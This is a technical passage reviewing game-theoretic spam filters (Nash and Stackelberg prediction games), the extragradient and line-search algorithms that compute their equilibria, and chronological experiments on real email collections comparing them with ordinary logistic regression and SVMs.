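In the original game about "pills", both regularization strengths are 1 and the equilibrium is at $w \approx 0.346$, $x' \approx 0.803$. At the starting point $w = 0$, $x' = 1$, the learner's cost is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Its best response is the ordinary weight 0.401, which lowers the cost to 0.593. The sender has no reason to change the message, because the filter ignores it, so the total possible reduction in cost is 0.100. The full step lowers this total to 0.028, so the algorithm accepts it.

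| Iteration | $w$ | $x'$ | Learner's best response | Sender's best response | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 0.401 | 1 | 0.1001 |
| **1** | 0.401 | 1 | 0.401 | 0.769 | 0.0278 |
| **2** | 0.401 | 0.769 | 0.335 | 0.769 | 0.0025 |
| **3** | 0.335 | 0.769 | 0.335 | 0.810 | 0.0009 |
| **4** | 0.335 | 0.810 | 0.348 | 0.810 | 0.0001 |

On this game, the algorithm accepts every full step, and in each iteration one player is already at its best response. The algorithm therefore does the same thing as having the players take turns moving to their best responses.

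The line search matters when both strengths are 0.2. The full step from $(0, 1)$ takes $w$ to 1.18 and raises $M$ from 0.286 to 0.794, because the sender can now gain a lot by disguising the message. The algorithm rejects this step and tries a fifth of it, which takes $w$ to about 0.24 and lowers $M$ to 0.221. Near the equilibrium, full steps towards both best responses more than double the error, while steps of a fifth shrink it by about 8% each, so the players spiral inwards instead of cycling.

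#### When a shorter step is sure to help

The line search can succeed only if a sufficiently short step towards the best responses lowers $M$. Von Heusinger and Kanzow prove that such a step lowers $M$ if a certain matrix of second derivatives is positive definite. Brückner and colleagues take this matrix to be the pseudo-Jacobian, which is positive definite everywhere under the conditions of their uniqueness theorem.

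The two matrices are not quite the same. In the pseudo-Jacobian, all rows come from the same pair of choices. In von Heusinger and Kanzow's matrix, each player's second derivatives come from a pair in which only that player has deviated, so different players' entries can come from different points. Take the game with a single legitimate message and both strengths equal to 1, which is just enough for the uniqueness theorem to apply. If the current pair is $(0.1, 0.1)$ and both players consider deviating to 24, von Heusinger and Kanzow's matrix is approximately

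$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 1.10 \\ 1.10 & 1.00 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is not positive definite. Neither player would want to deviate that far, so the example does not show that the line search fails. It does show that the uniqueness theorem alone is not enough to apply their result.

### Method two: extragradient descent

The line search method has to solve several optimization problems in every iteration. The second method mostly needs only gradients. It starts from the condition in Rosen's uniqueness argument that at an equilibrium $a^*$, no permitted step takes any player downhill:

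$$g_r(a^*) \cdot (a - a^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every permitted } a.$$

Finding a point $a^*$ that satisfies this inequality is a variational inequality problem. Every solution is an equilibrium. If $a$ differs from $a^*$ only in one player's choice, the inequality means that this player's cost does not initially fall in any permitted direction, and because the cost is convex, it does not fall farther along either.

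Extragradient methods take a trial step, compute the gradient at the trial point, and then use that gradient to move from the original point. In the game with costs $wx'$ and $-wx'$, the trial step from $(1, 0)$ leads to $(1, 0.1)$. The gradient there has a small component pointing away from the equilibrium, so a downhill step from $(1, 0)$ leads to $(0.99, 0.1)$, about 0.995 from the equilibrium. Using the gradient at the trial point therefore turns the outward spiral into an inward one.

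Brückner and colleagues use a version that sets both step sizes automatically. $\Pi$ denotes projection, which replaces a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. If weight vectors have a maximum length, for example, projection shortens any that exceed it. One iteration from the current pair $a$ has three steps.

1. **Choose a direction.** Take a full gradient step, project the result and subtract the starting point: $d = \Pi(a - g_r(a)) - a$.
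2. **Find a trial point.** Try $t = 1, \beta, \beta^2, \ldots$ until the trial point $\bar{a} = a + t d$ satisfies $-g_r(\bar{a}) \cdot d \ge \delta\, |d|^2$. This means that the direction $d$ still leads downhill at the trial point.
3. **Move from the original point.** Use the gradient at the trial point:

$$a_{\text{new}} = \Pi\left(a - \gamma\, g_r(\bar{a})\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{g_r(\bar{a}) \cdot (a - \bar{a})}{|g_r(\bar{a})|^2}.$$

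The formula for $\gamma$ has a geometric meaning. Consider the flat surface through $\bar{a}$ at right angles to $g_r(\bar{a})$. The test in step 2 guarantees that the current pair $a$ lies on the uphill side of it, where $g_r(\bar{a}) \cdot (a - \bar{a})$ is positive. The equilibrium lies on the other side. By strict monotonicity and the variational inequality,

$$g_r(\bar{a}) \cdot (\bar{a} - a^*) > g_r(a^*) \cdot (\bar{a} - a^*) \ge 0,$$

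unless the trial point is already the equilibrium. The step size $\gamma$ is exactly the one that moves $a$ onto the surface by the shortest route. This brings it closer to every point on the other side, including $a^*$. Projection cannot undo the gain, because the nearest permitted point is at least as close to any other permitted point as the original was. Therefore

$$|a_{\text{new}} - a^*|^2 \le |a - a^*|^2 - \gamma^2\, |g_r(\bar{a})|^2.$$

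Each iteration reduces the distance to the equilibrium, even though the algorithm never uses the equilibrium's location. Since the distance cannot fall below zero, the moves must eventually become arbitrarily small. A standard argument shows that this can happen only if the iterates approach a point where $d = 0$, and such a point solves the variational inequality. Strict monotonicity ensures that this solution is unique.

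#### The one-message example again

With both strengths at 1, the pseudo-gradient of the game about "pills" is

$$g(w, x') = \begin{pmatrix} w - x'\,\sigma(-wx') \\ x' - 1 + w\,\sigma(wx') \end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(0, 1)$ the pseudo-gradient is $(-0.5, 0)$, so the full trial step leads to $(0.5, 1)$, where the pseudo-gradient is $(0.122, 0.311)$. Its first entry is positive, which means the learner has gone too far, and the trial point fails the test. A fifth of the step leads to $(0.1, 1)$, where the pseudo-gradient is $(-0.375, 0.052)$. This point passes. The formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.262$, and the new pair is $(0.098, 0.986)$.

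| Iteration | Trial point | Pseudo-gradient there | New pair $(w, x')$ | Distance to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | | | (0, 1) | 0.398 |
| **1** | (0.100, 1.000) | (−0.375, 0.052) | (0.098, 0.986) | 0.308 |
| **2** | (0.172, 0.979) | (−0.276, 0.072) | (0.169, 0.968) | 0.241 |
| **3** | (0.224, 0.956) | (−0.202, 0.080) | (0.221, 0.947) | 0.191 |

The sender's gradient is zero at $(0, 1)$, but it still starts to disguise the message in the first iteration because it reacts to the filter at the trial point, where "pills" already has some weight.

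After three iterations, extragradient descent has covered about half the distance to the equilibrium. The line search method has by then reduced the distance to 0.036, but each of its iterations requires much more computation.

### Tests on real mail

Brückner and colleagues tested whether extragradient descent and the line search method find the same equilibrium. They used Nash logistic regression with equal cost factors, so the condition for a unique equilibrium is $\rho_L \ge 1/\rho_G$. For each of four values of $\rho_G$ between 1 and 64, they set $\rho_L$ to twice this bound, to the bound itself, and to several values below it. In each of 10 repetitions, they drew 400 emails at random from an email provider's collection. They ran extragradient descent from a random starting point until it converged, then ran the line search method on the same emails from a different random starting point.

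| $\rho_L$ compared with the bound | Result |
|---|---|
| **At or above it** | Both methods always reach the same equilibrium |
| **Below it by a factor of up to 4** | Still the same equilibrium in every repetition |
| **Below it by a factor of 8 or 16** | Some runs fail to converge or head for different equilibria |

(These factors come from the text of the paper. The legend of the accompanying plot gives the two largest as 16 and 64.)

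When the bound held, the two solutions matched to within numerical accuracy. The weights of ordinary logistic regression were at a distance of 0.01 to 2 from the equilibrium, so the game does lead to a different filter.

The agreement slightly below the bound is weaker evidence because, as Brückner and colleagues note, there may be a second equilibrium that the algorithms are unlikely to find. Failures far below the bound are expected in theory. Without a positive definite pseudo-Jacobian, a step towards the best responses may not lower $M$, and the surface in the extragradient method may no longer separate the current pair from the equilibrium. Runs that end at different filters are a practical warning that the game may have several equilibria, but agreement among all runs does not prove that there is only one.

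#### Run times

Brückner and colleagues also measured training times on between 50 and 3,200 emails, and found neither the line search method nor extragradient descent clearly faster. The line search method usually needs only a few iterations, but it took up to 150 times as long as training the corresponding i.i.d. baseline. Extragradient descent needs much less computation per iteration, but often takes several thousand iterations to converge fully.

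The run times are long partly because the problem is large. Even with the kernel PCA map, the data generator chooses $n^2$ numbers, which is more than 10 million for 3,200 emails. In the line search method, the equation for $z_i$ at the beginning of this section can reduce the data generator's best response to one unknown per email.

Large differences in curvature also slow extragradient descent. The data generator's regularizer has a curvature of only $\rho_G/n$, which is 0.02 with $\rho_G = 8$ and 400 emails. In the learner's directions, the curvature can reach about 50 if each message contains 200 distinct words. Steps short enough for the steep directions make very slow progress in the flat ones, which probably accounts for many of the thousands of iterations. The line search method avoids this problem because each player moves directly to the minimum of its own cost.

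### What newer results would change

The 2012 extragradient method is guaranteed to converge eventually. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2026) explains that early versions with automatic step sizes generally had no guaranteed speed. Later work established speeds, but mostly for the average of all the points visited, or for step sizes based on a known Lipschitz constant, which is the most the pseudo-gradient can change per unit of distance.

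Neither kind of result suits prediction games well. Averaging the filters from all iterations would make a Nash support vector machine less sparse, because it would include messages that mattered only early on. A step size based on the Lipschitz constant would be tiny, because the constant grows with the permitted size of the weights and messages, and both may be very large.

Shen and Kılınç-Karzan's algorithms estimate the constant near the current point instead. They prove that after $T$ iterations, the error at the last point, measured by how far it is from satisfying the variational inequality, shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. The result requires only monotonicity, and two of their algorithms do not need a Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere. These two carry the step size over from one iteration to the next, and only finitely many trial steps fail in the whole run. In the one-message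 example, the 2012 method starts again from the full step in each of the three iterations, and each time this first attempt fails and wastes a gradient evaluation. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan did not test their algorithms on prediction games, so the actual saving is unknown.

Faster methods may be possible. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) compares the known speed of extragradient methods with the theoretical limit for monotone problems. Reducing the size of the gradient by a factor of 100 can take 10,000 times as many iterations at the known speed, but would take 100 times as many at the limit. The paper studies ways to speed up optimistic gradient methods, which look ahead by reusing an earlier gradient instead of computing a second one in each iteration.

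These rates are for the hardest monotone problems. A prediction game that meets the uniqueness condition is easier because its pseudo-Jacobian is positive definite by at least a fixed margin on the permitted set. With a suitable step size, the error then falls by at least a constant factor per iteration. But if the margin is 0.02 or less, this factor can be so close to 1 that the general rates give a better guarantee for the first several thousand iterations.

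A recent method by Shugart and Altschuler makes simple gradient steps converge by occasionally letting a player step in a direction that increases its own cost. The method relies on the structure of minimax problems and does not extend to monotone games in general. It could help with a prediction game only if the game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game and the joint cost is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the data generator's.

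Marrinan and colleagues minimize a smoothed version of $M$ without assuming monotonicity, so their method is a candidate for games that the uniqueness theorem does not cover, such as those in which the two losses have different curvature. The method also allows approximate best responses and costs estimated from random samples. Without monotonicity, though, the guarantee is weaker. The method approaches a point where the smoothed $M$ is flat, but this point is sure to be an equilibrium only under a further condition.

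## How well do equilibrium classifiers filter spam?

On real mail, equilibrium filters usually do better than ordinary filters trained on the same few hundred messages, if the mail they classify is newer than the training mail. Their advantage shrinks as the training set grows. Most of the evidence comes from the two papers that introduced the method, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) and Brückner et al. (2012).

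### Training on old mail, testing on new mail

The basic test in both papers is to sort a collection of emails by date, train filters on a small sample of the oldest messages, and apply them to the later mail. The senders could not react to these filters, because all the mail had arrived before anyone trained them. The test shows whether a filter built for an imagined reaction copes with the changes that real senders later made, whatever their reasons.

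Brückner and Scheffer used 65,000 public emails from 2000 to 2002 and 40,000 private ones from 2000 to 2007. They drew 200 training messages at random from the oldest 6,000 and repeated this 50 times. They measured performance by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a filter scores a random spam message higher than a random legitimate one.

On both collections, the Nash model and the minimax solution of the joint cost did significantly better than logistic regression and the ordinary SVM. The SVM for invariances, the worst-case method of Teo and colleagues, also beat the ordinary filters, but by less. The differences were small, since the plots run only from 0.98 or 0.985 to 1. They can still matter, because a rise from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the share of pairs that the filter ranks in the wrong order.

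The 2012 study used four larger collections, in which between 65% and 77% of the mail was spam.

| Collection | Emails | Period |
|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| **Mailing lists** | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| **Private** | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| **TREC 2007** | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

In the mailing list collection, the legitimate mail came from public lists and the spam came from a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. A filter may therefore do well on this collection partly by recognizing each message's source. TREC 2007 is a public benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

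Brückner and colleagues trained each filter 20 times on samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages, and divided the later mail in each collection into 20 consecutive periods. They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). For example, a filter with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90 has an F-measure of about 0.92.

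They then checked whether the difference in F-measure between each pair of filters was statistically significant in each period. Four collections with 20 periods each give 80 comparisons per pair. The table shows how many of these each Nash filter won and lost. The difference was not significant in the rest.

| Opponent | Nash logistic regression | Nash SVM |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 59:5 | 71:2 |
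| **Ordinary SVM** | 57:8 | 65:2 |
| **SVM for invariances** | 57:5 | 57:3 |
| **SVM with trigonometric loss** | 70:2 | 74:2 |

Between the two Nash filters, the Nash SVM won 30:22.

The last row of the table shows that the Nash SVM's success comes from the altered training data, not from its unusual loss. The SVM with trigonometric loss has the same learner's cost as the Nash SVM but trains on unaltered mail. It was the weakest of the six filters and lost to the ordinary SVM 0:53. With the imagined senders added, the same loss function produced the strongest filter.

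Training for the worst case, as the SVM for invariances does, helped much less. It beat logistic regression 29 to 19 but lost to the ordinary SVM 20 to 30. Brückner and colleagues nevertheless rank it above the ordinary SVM in their text.

On TREC 2007, all the methods performed similarly, with a slight advantage for the Nash SVM. Brückner and colleagues attribute this to the short collection period, since mail from April and July of the same year probably follows nearly the same distribution. Their explanation fits the idea behind the method, which should help only if the mail changes.

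The win counts show how consistent the advantage is, but not how large. They are also weaker evidence than 80 independent trials, because the same trained filters are tested on every period in a collection.

The F-measure is a questionable guide to what a provider wants. It gives a blocked legitimate message the same weight as a missed spam message, whereas Dalvi and colleagues penalized blocking legitimate messages much more heavily. A poor filter can also have a high F-measure when most mail is spam. A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of spam, so its F-measure would be between 0.79 and 0.87 on collections with 65% to 77% spam.

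#### More training data

On the provider's mail, Brückner and colleagues also varied the number of training messages from 50 to 3,200. The Nash filters did significantly better than the ordinary ones, but the gap narrowed as the number of messages grew. Brückner and colleagues conclude that Nash filters help most with small to medium samples.

This limits the method's practical value. According to Brückner, real spam filters learn from millions of emails with hundreds of thousands of features, and some of the proposed methods cannot handle that much data. None of these experiments shows whether any advantage would remain at that scale.

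The Nash filters' advantage on later mail probably has to do with change over time rather than with less overfitting. Brückner and colleagues also tested their filters on unaltered mail from the same early period as the training mail, and there the ordinary filters generally did better. Less overfitting, which matters most with small samples, would have helped the Nash filters on that mail too.

### Does it pay to model separate interests?

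If an equilibrium filter beats an ordinary one, it helps to expect some reaction from senders. Testing whether it also helps to give the senders costs of their own requires a comparison with a filter trained against a purely hostile opponent, which might do just as well. Brückner and Scheffer made this comparison on the same mail.

In the main test, where the two players' losses were essentially opposite, the Nash model had no advantage over the minimax solution of the joint cost.

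They then gave the players different cost factors. The provider's were proportional to file size, because the provider has to store every message the filter lets through. The spammer's were 1 for every spam message and 0 for every legitimate one.

The comparison varied the threshold above which each filter blocks a message. A very low threshold blocks all mail, so the provider needs no storage. Raising the threshold lets through more legitimate mail but also more spam, which the provider has to store, until the filter delivers everything. Each filter therefore has a curve that shows how much storage it needs to deliver a given share of legitimate mail.

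The Nash model with these cost factors needed less storage than all the reference methods at almost every threshold, often by several standard errors. Logistic regression and the SVM improved when Brückner and Scheffer gave them the file sizes too, but both methods still did worse than the Nash model, so knowing which messages are large explains only part of its lead.

Together, the two tests are the most direct evidence in either paper that modeling interests that are not strictly opposed helps. Both tests used the same mail and competing methods, and the Nash model outperformed the minimax solution only when the players' priorities differed, as the theory of equivalent zero-sum games predicts.

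Some of the Nash filter's lead over the minimax solution may come from the file sizes alone. Brückner and Scheffer did not give the file sizes to the minimax method because, they argued, it cannot represent different costs for the two players. But it could have used the learner's cost factors for both. Comparing that filter with the Nash filter would have strengthened the evidence by showing how much it helps to get the spammer's priorities right.

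The plots are also limited to filters that deliver between 84% and 96% of legitimate mail in the public collection and between 92% and 98% in the private one. Even at 98%, a filter blocks one legitimate message in 50, which few providers would accept.

The 2012 study did not repeat the storage experiment. Brückner and colleagues had no information about the costs of individual messages, so they gave all messages equal cost factors throughout. Their Nash filters clearly beat the SVM for invariances, but this does not isolate the effect of separate interests because the methods differ in other ways too. For example, the SVM for invariances uses the hinge loss, and its adversary can only delete words. In a cleaner comparison in Brückner's thesis, between models in which the learner moves first, one with a logistic loss for the data generator beat one with a worst-case loss 48:9.

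### A simulated sender who plays the equilibrium

Nobody knows whether real spammers play the equilibrium, so the chronological tests cannot show how well a Nash filter works against the senders it was designed for. Brückner and colleagues therefore simulated such senders. The learner trained on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. The data generator computed the equilibrium from a different sample of the same size and from the same period, then changed its messages accordingly. The two players used separate data, as they would have to in reality.

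The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions, on the data generator's mail before and after the changes.

| | Ordinary filter, unaltered mail | Nash filter, unaltered mail | Ordinary filter, altered mail | Nash filter, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | | | | |
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
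| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| **SVM** | | | | |
| Email provider | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

On the provider's mail, the changes lowered the F-measure of logistic regression from 0.957 to 0.912, while that of Nash logistic regression barely changed, from 0.924 to 0.925. Both Nash filters significantly outperformed their ordinary counterparts on altered mail in all four collections.

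This robustness comes with a lower F-measure when nobody attacks. On the provider's mail, Nash logistic regression scores 0.013 higher than ordinary logistic regression if senders play the equilibrium, but 0.033 lower if they change nothing. If senders do one or the other at random, its average is higher only if they attack more than about 72% of the time. That threshold is about 65% on the private mail, but only about 14% on the mailing lists and TREC 2007. The Nash SVM loses only 0.016 on the provider's unaltered mail, and on TREC 2007 it does slightly better than the ordinary SVM even without an attack.

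The simulation favours the Nash filters because the senders behave exactly as the model assumes. But it also helps the ordinary filters, because the senders prepare for a Nash filter and do not adjust when they face an ordinary one. Senders who knew that the provider used plain logistic regression would change the words that filter relies on most, and would probably lower its F-measure further.

### What the imagined senders change

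The model allows the data generator to change legitimate mail as well as spam, although most honest senders never think about spam filters. To check whether the equilibrium reflects this, Brückner and colleagues measured the average number of words added and deleted per message. The figures below are for Nash logistic regression.

| | Added to legitimate mail | Deleted from legitimate mail | Added to spam | Deleted from spam |
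|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 0.7 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 31.2 |
| **Mailing lists** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| **Private** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 24.3 | 11.2 |
| **TREC 2007** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 15.0 | 11.4 |

Legitimate mail hardly changes. On the provider's mail, the total change per spam message is about 32 times that per legitimate message. This difference follows from the equilibrium conditions, without any special rule for honest senders. The Nash SVM shows the same pattern with somewhat smaller changes to spam, such as 17.9 additions and 23.8 deletions on the provider's mail. The SVM for invariances assumes an adversary that may delete up to 25 words from each spam message, and this adversary deletes an average of 23.9 to 24.8.

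The numbers for the Nash filters, however, are sums of fractional changes over the entire vocabulary, not counts of whole words. Since every message moves directly against the filter's weights, the ratio of additions to deletions should be the same for spam and legitimate mail, and it is, apart from rounding. On the private mail, for instance, both classes have about two additions for every deletion.

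A spam message with "31.2 deletions" has lost small amounts of many words rather than 31 whole words. The model is roughly right about the division between honest and abusive senders, but it does not represent the edits accurately.

The changes grow as $\rho_G$ falls. In the plots of this, Brückner and colleagues fixed $\rho_L$ at $1/n$, which is 0.0025 for 400 emails, and varied $\rho_G$ between about 1 and 100. With that $\rho_L$, the theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium only when $\rho_G$ is at least 400, so it does not guarantee uniqueness for any of the plotted equilibria.

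### Setting the data generator's regularizer

The learner has to choose $\rho_G$, and with it the amount of change to prepare for, before the senders have reacted.

The usual way to set such a parameter is to try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data, which are labelled messages the learner did not train on. Brückner and colleagues tried this, training on the oldest 2,000 emails of each collection, holding out the next 2,000, and testing on the rest. They hoped the held-out mail would already show some of the changes in later mail.

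Changing $\rho_G$ had almost no effect on the F-measure on held-out mail, but a much stronger effect on the test mail. Brückner and colleagues conclude that $\rho_G$ is hard to estimate without labelled mail from after the change or some other knowledge about the senders. The learner's own $\rho_L$ was easier to estimate because, for any fixed $\rho_G$, the value that worked best on held-out mail was close to the best value for the test mail, especially if they increased it slightly.

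For the other experiments, they set $\rho_G$ to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM, because these values generally did best on held-out mail for many values of $\rho_L$. With equal cost factors, a $\rho_G$ of 8 means that the imagined senders shift a blocked message by at most an eighth of the weight vector. They did not use the test mail to choose these values, so the win counts do not come from tuning on it. But the held-out F-measure hardly depended on $\rho_G$, so there was little reason to prefer 8 to other values, and a provider with different mail could not be confident that 8 would work.

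The earlier study has the same problem. Brückner and Scheffer set both players' regularizers by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a different part of the training mail. All of that mail came from the same early period, so it contained even less information about later changes.

A provider that runs a filter for years is better placed to choose $\rho_G$ than these experiments suggest. It keeps receiving labelled mail from senders who have had time to adapt, so it could check which value would have worked best over the past few months. Using that value assumes that senders will adapt about as much as they did before. Brückner suggests also drawing on experts in fields such as network intrusion and credit card fraud, who may know which changes are likely.

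### Change that has nothing to do with the filter

Mail also changes because products, events and writing habits change. A filter that performs well on later mail may therefore be robust to change in general, even if its model of the senders is inaccurate.

An experiment in Brückner's thesis suggests how important such changes are. The learner received 400 labelled old messages and 400 unlabelled messages from each later period, so it could give more weight to the old messages that most resembled the new mail. This reweighting had improved predictions in other fields, but here it significantly improved them only on the mailing lists.

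Brückner attributes this to spam campaigns changing their subject. If the old spam advertises watches and the new spam advertises drugs, no choice of weights makes the old messages representative of the new ones. The same problem limits the equilibrium filter, because its forecast of future spam consists of old messages that have been disguised but still advertise the same products.

The Nash filters nevertheless did better than the ordinary ones on this kind of mail, possibly because the imagined senders make old spam less typical, so the learner relies less on the exact wording of past campaigns. The experiments do not separate this effect from the benefit of correctly predicting how spammers evade filters. That would require deploying a Nash filter and an ordinary filter and comparing how senders respond to each.

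The results may also not hold for current spam, because the newest message in either study dates from 2010, long before spammers could have a language model rewrite every message. All the filters are linear in the words, so the results give little evidence of how the approach would compare with the deep learning filters now in use.

### Tests by other researchers

Few other researchers seem to have tested these filters on real mail. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* includes the Nash SVM in one such test, and its result on spam is unfavourable. The test uses 1,000 selected words from the TREC 2007 emails, with 1,000 messages for training and about 2,000 later ones for testing. It measures the share of spam that a filter catches when it wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, which is closer to a provider's priorities than the F-measure.

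The simulated attacker in this test knows the filter perfectly. It may add or remove a fixed number of whole words and picks those with the largest weights. Before the attack, all the filters did very well. As the number of changes grew, the Nash SVM proved no more robust than an ordinary SVM, whereas the SVM for invariances held up better. (The Nash SVM did outperform the ordinary one on handwritten digits, but not on malware.)

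*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* attributes the robustness of the better filters to weights spread more evenly over the words, which force the attacker to change more of them. The Nash SVM's penalty on changes does little to encourage even weights. If a sender can move a message by a distance $d$, the score falls by at most $d$ times the length of the weight vector $w$, which an ordinary regularizer already penalizes. The SVM for invariances is instead trained to withstand changes to the most useful words, so relying on a few of them is risky.

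The Nash SVM was not designed for this attacker, whose only cost is the limit on changes. But the test was meant to show what happens when attackers depart from the assumed objective, and a real provider is also uncertain about its attackers' objectives. The result also comes from the collection on which the Nash filters had the smallest advantage in 2012.

Other papers test related models on spam. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) combines machine learning with a game-based model of the attacker and compares the resulting filter with naive Bayes. Its roughly 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006 match the mailing list collection in size and period. The test mail comes from the four years after the training mail, and the results suggest that the combined filter defends well against new attacks. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021)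 includes a Nash equilibrium strategy among its baselines for spam classification, but a simulated adversary again changes the test mail.

Outside email, researchers have mostly applied equilibrium methods to fraud, using different games from those used for email. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) builds a credit card fraud game from a public dataset of real transactions. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, 2026) uses the equilibrium of a game between fraudsters and a detector to choose which features of a transaction the detector should use. Both papers assume that each side has its own costs and gains, but neither tests Nash logistic regression or the Nash SVM.

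## What changes if the adversary sees the classifier before acting?

A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send test messages and see which ones reach the inbox. After a few rounds, the spammer knows a good deal about the filter before writing the real campaign, so the two players no longer move simultaneously. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, raised this objection to their earlier model, warning that a learner may be unwise to play the Nash equilibrium if the data generator can probe the filter. They proposed a game in which the learner commits to a filter and the data generator then responds.

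The altered mail $\dot{D}^*$ is the senders' best response to the equilibrium filter $w^*$. If they see $w^*$ before acting, they still choose $\dot{D}^*$, provided they have no equally good alternative, and the filter does no worse. But a learner who knows that senders will react can look for the filter that leads to the most favourable reaction, which may not be $w^*$.

### The learner commits first

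The Stackelberg prediction game has the same two costs as before. Write $R(w)$ for the set of best responses to the filter $w$, meaning all the altered versions of the mail that minimize $\theta_G(w, \dot{D})$. The learner solves

$$\min_{w}\, \max_{\dot{D} \in R(w)}\, \theta_L(w, \dot{D}).$$

This resembles the minimax problem, but the maximum covers only the senders' best responses, so the learner ignores changes that senders would not want to make. In the invented game with three filters, the learner's costs under those best responses are 6, 3 and 5. The learner therefore commits to the hardened filter, which has the cost of 3 and is also its choice at the Nash equilibrium.

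The learner still has to know the senders' costs and rely on the senders to minimize them, but the senders no longer need to know the learner's costs, because they can see the filter. The game also no longer needs to have exactly one Nash equilibrium. In the version of the formal-wording game with three equilibria, a learner who commits first can pick a weight of about 1.09 with either sign, and the sender sees the sign and adapts the wording to it.

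The computation is also harder, because the sender's optimization problem sits inside the learner's. Brückner and Scheffer cite a 1985 proof that such bilevel problems are NP-hard even if all costs and constraints are linear, so no efficient algorithm can solve all of them unless P = NP. Limits on what senders can write can also cause trouble for methods that rely on derivatives. For example, if a sender's best response to the weight $w$ is $1 - w$ but the altered value cannot be negative, the response has a kink at $w = 1$, where these methods can fail.

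Brückner and Scheffer avoid the kinks by letting the data generator choose any vector. Their theorem requires a data generator's loss that is convex and has a continuous slope, together with the usual squared-distance regularizer. Each message then has exactly one best response, because a convex loss plus a squared distance is strictly convex. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{n\, c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\, \ell_G'\!\left(w \cdot x_i + \tau_i |w|^2,\; y_i\right).$$

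This is the shift against the weights that also appears in Nash logistic regression. Inserting it into the learner's cost turns the two-level problem into an ordinary one:

$$\min_{w,\, \tau}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\, \ell_L\!\left(w \cdot x_i + \tau_i |w|^2,\; y_i\right) + \frac{\rho_L}{2} |w|^2,$$

subject to the equation for each $\tau_i$. The data generator's part has shrunk from a whole vector per message to one number. The problem is generally not convex, though, so standard solvers may stop at a filter that is only locally optimal.

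### A linear loss gives uneven margins

The equation for $\tau_i$ becomes trivial if the data generator's loss is the score itself. The slope is then always 1, so $\tau_i = -n c_{G,i}/\rho_G$, whatever the message says. If the learner has the hinge loss, its loss on message $i$ is zero exactly when

$$y_i\, w \cdot x_i \;\ge\; 1 + y_i \kappa_i, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{n\, c_{G,i}}{\rho_G}\, |w|^2.$$

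An ordinary SVM requires a margin of 1 from both classes. Here, an unaltered spam message must score at least $1 + \kappa_i$, so that it still scores at least 1 after its sender's disguise lowers the score by $\kappa_i$. A legitimate message must score only $-1 + \kappa_i$ or lower, because its sender will lower the score by the same amount. The result is an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins, and the game gives a reason for the unevenness. As $\rho_G$ grows, $\kappa_i$ approaches zero and the filter approaches the ordinary SVM.

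The linear loss models honest senders crudely. With equal cost factors, a sender whose message the filter would deliver anyway changes it as much as a spammer changes a blocked one. The logistic loss avoids this, as it does in Nash logistic regression. In Brückner and Scheffer's logistic model with $\rho_G = 16$, senders added an average of 0.3 words to each legitimate message and deleted 0.3, compared with 9.9 added and 11.6 deleted for spam.

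### One spam message again

The effect of moving first is easiest to see in a small invented game. The only training message is a spam message with $x = 1$, both regularization strengths are 1, the learner has the logistic loss and the sender's loss is the score. The sender minimizes $wx' + \tfrac{1}{2}(x' - 1)^2$, so its best response is $x' = 1 - w$. With $\sigma$ as before, the learner's weight satisfies

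$$\text{Nash: } w = (1 - w)\,\sigma(-w(1 - w)), \qquad \text{Stackelberg: } w = (1 - 2w)\,\sigma(-w(1 - w)).$$

At the Nash equilibrium, the learner takes $x'$ as given, so another unit of weight seems to add $x' = 1 - w$ to the score. A learner who commits first knows the score will be $w(1 - w)$, which rises by only $1 - 2w$ per unit of weight because the sender responds by disguising the message more. Each equation has exactly one solution, although the uniqueness theorem does not cover this pair of losses. The table shows what happens if the sender sees each filter before acting.

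| Filter | Weight $w$ | Altered value $x'$ | Learner's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary logistic regression** | 0.401 | 0.599 | 0.661 | 0.321 |
| **Nash** | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.640 | 0.261 |
| **Stackelberg** | 0.238 | 0.762 | 0.635 | 0.210 |

Most of the learner's gain comes from expecting the sender to react. Accounting for how that reaction depends on the filter lowers the learner's cost by less than a further 1%. The sender gains too, because it has less to disguise from a milder filter.

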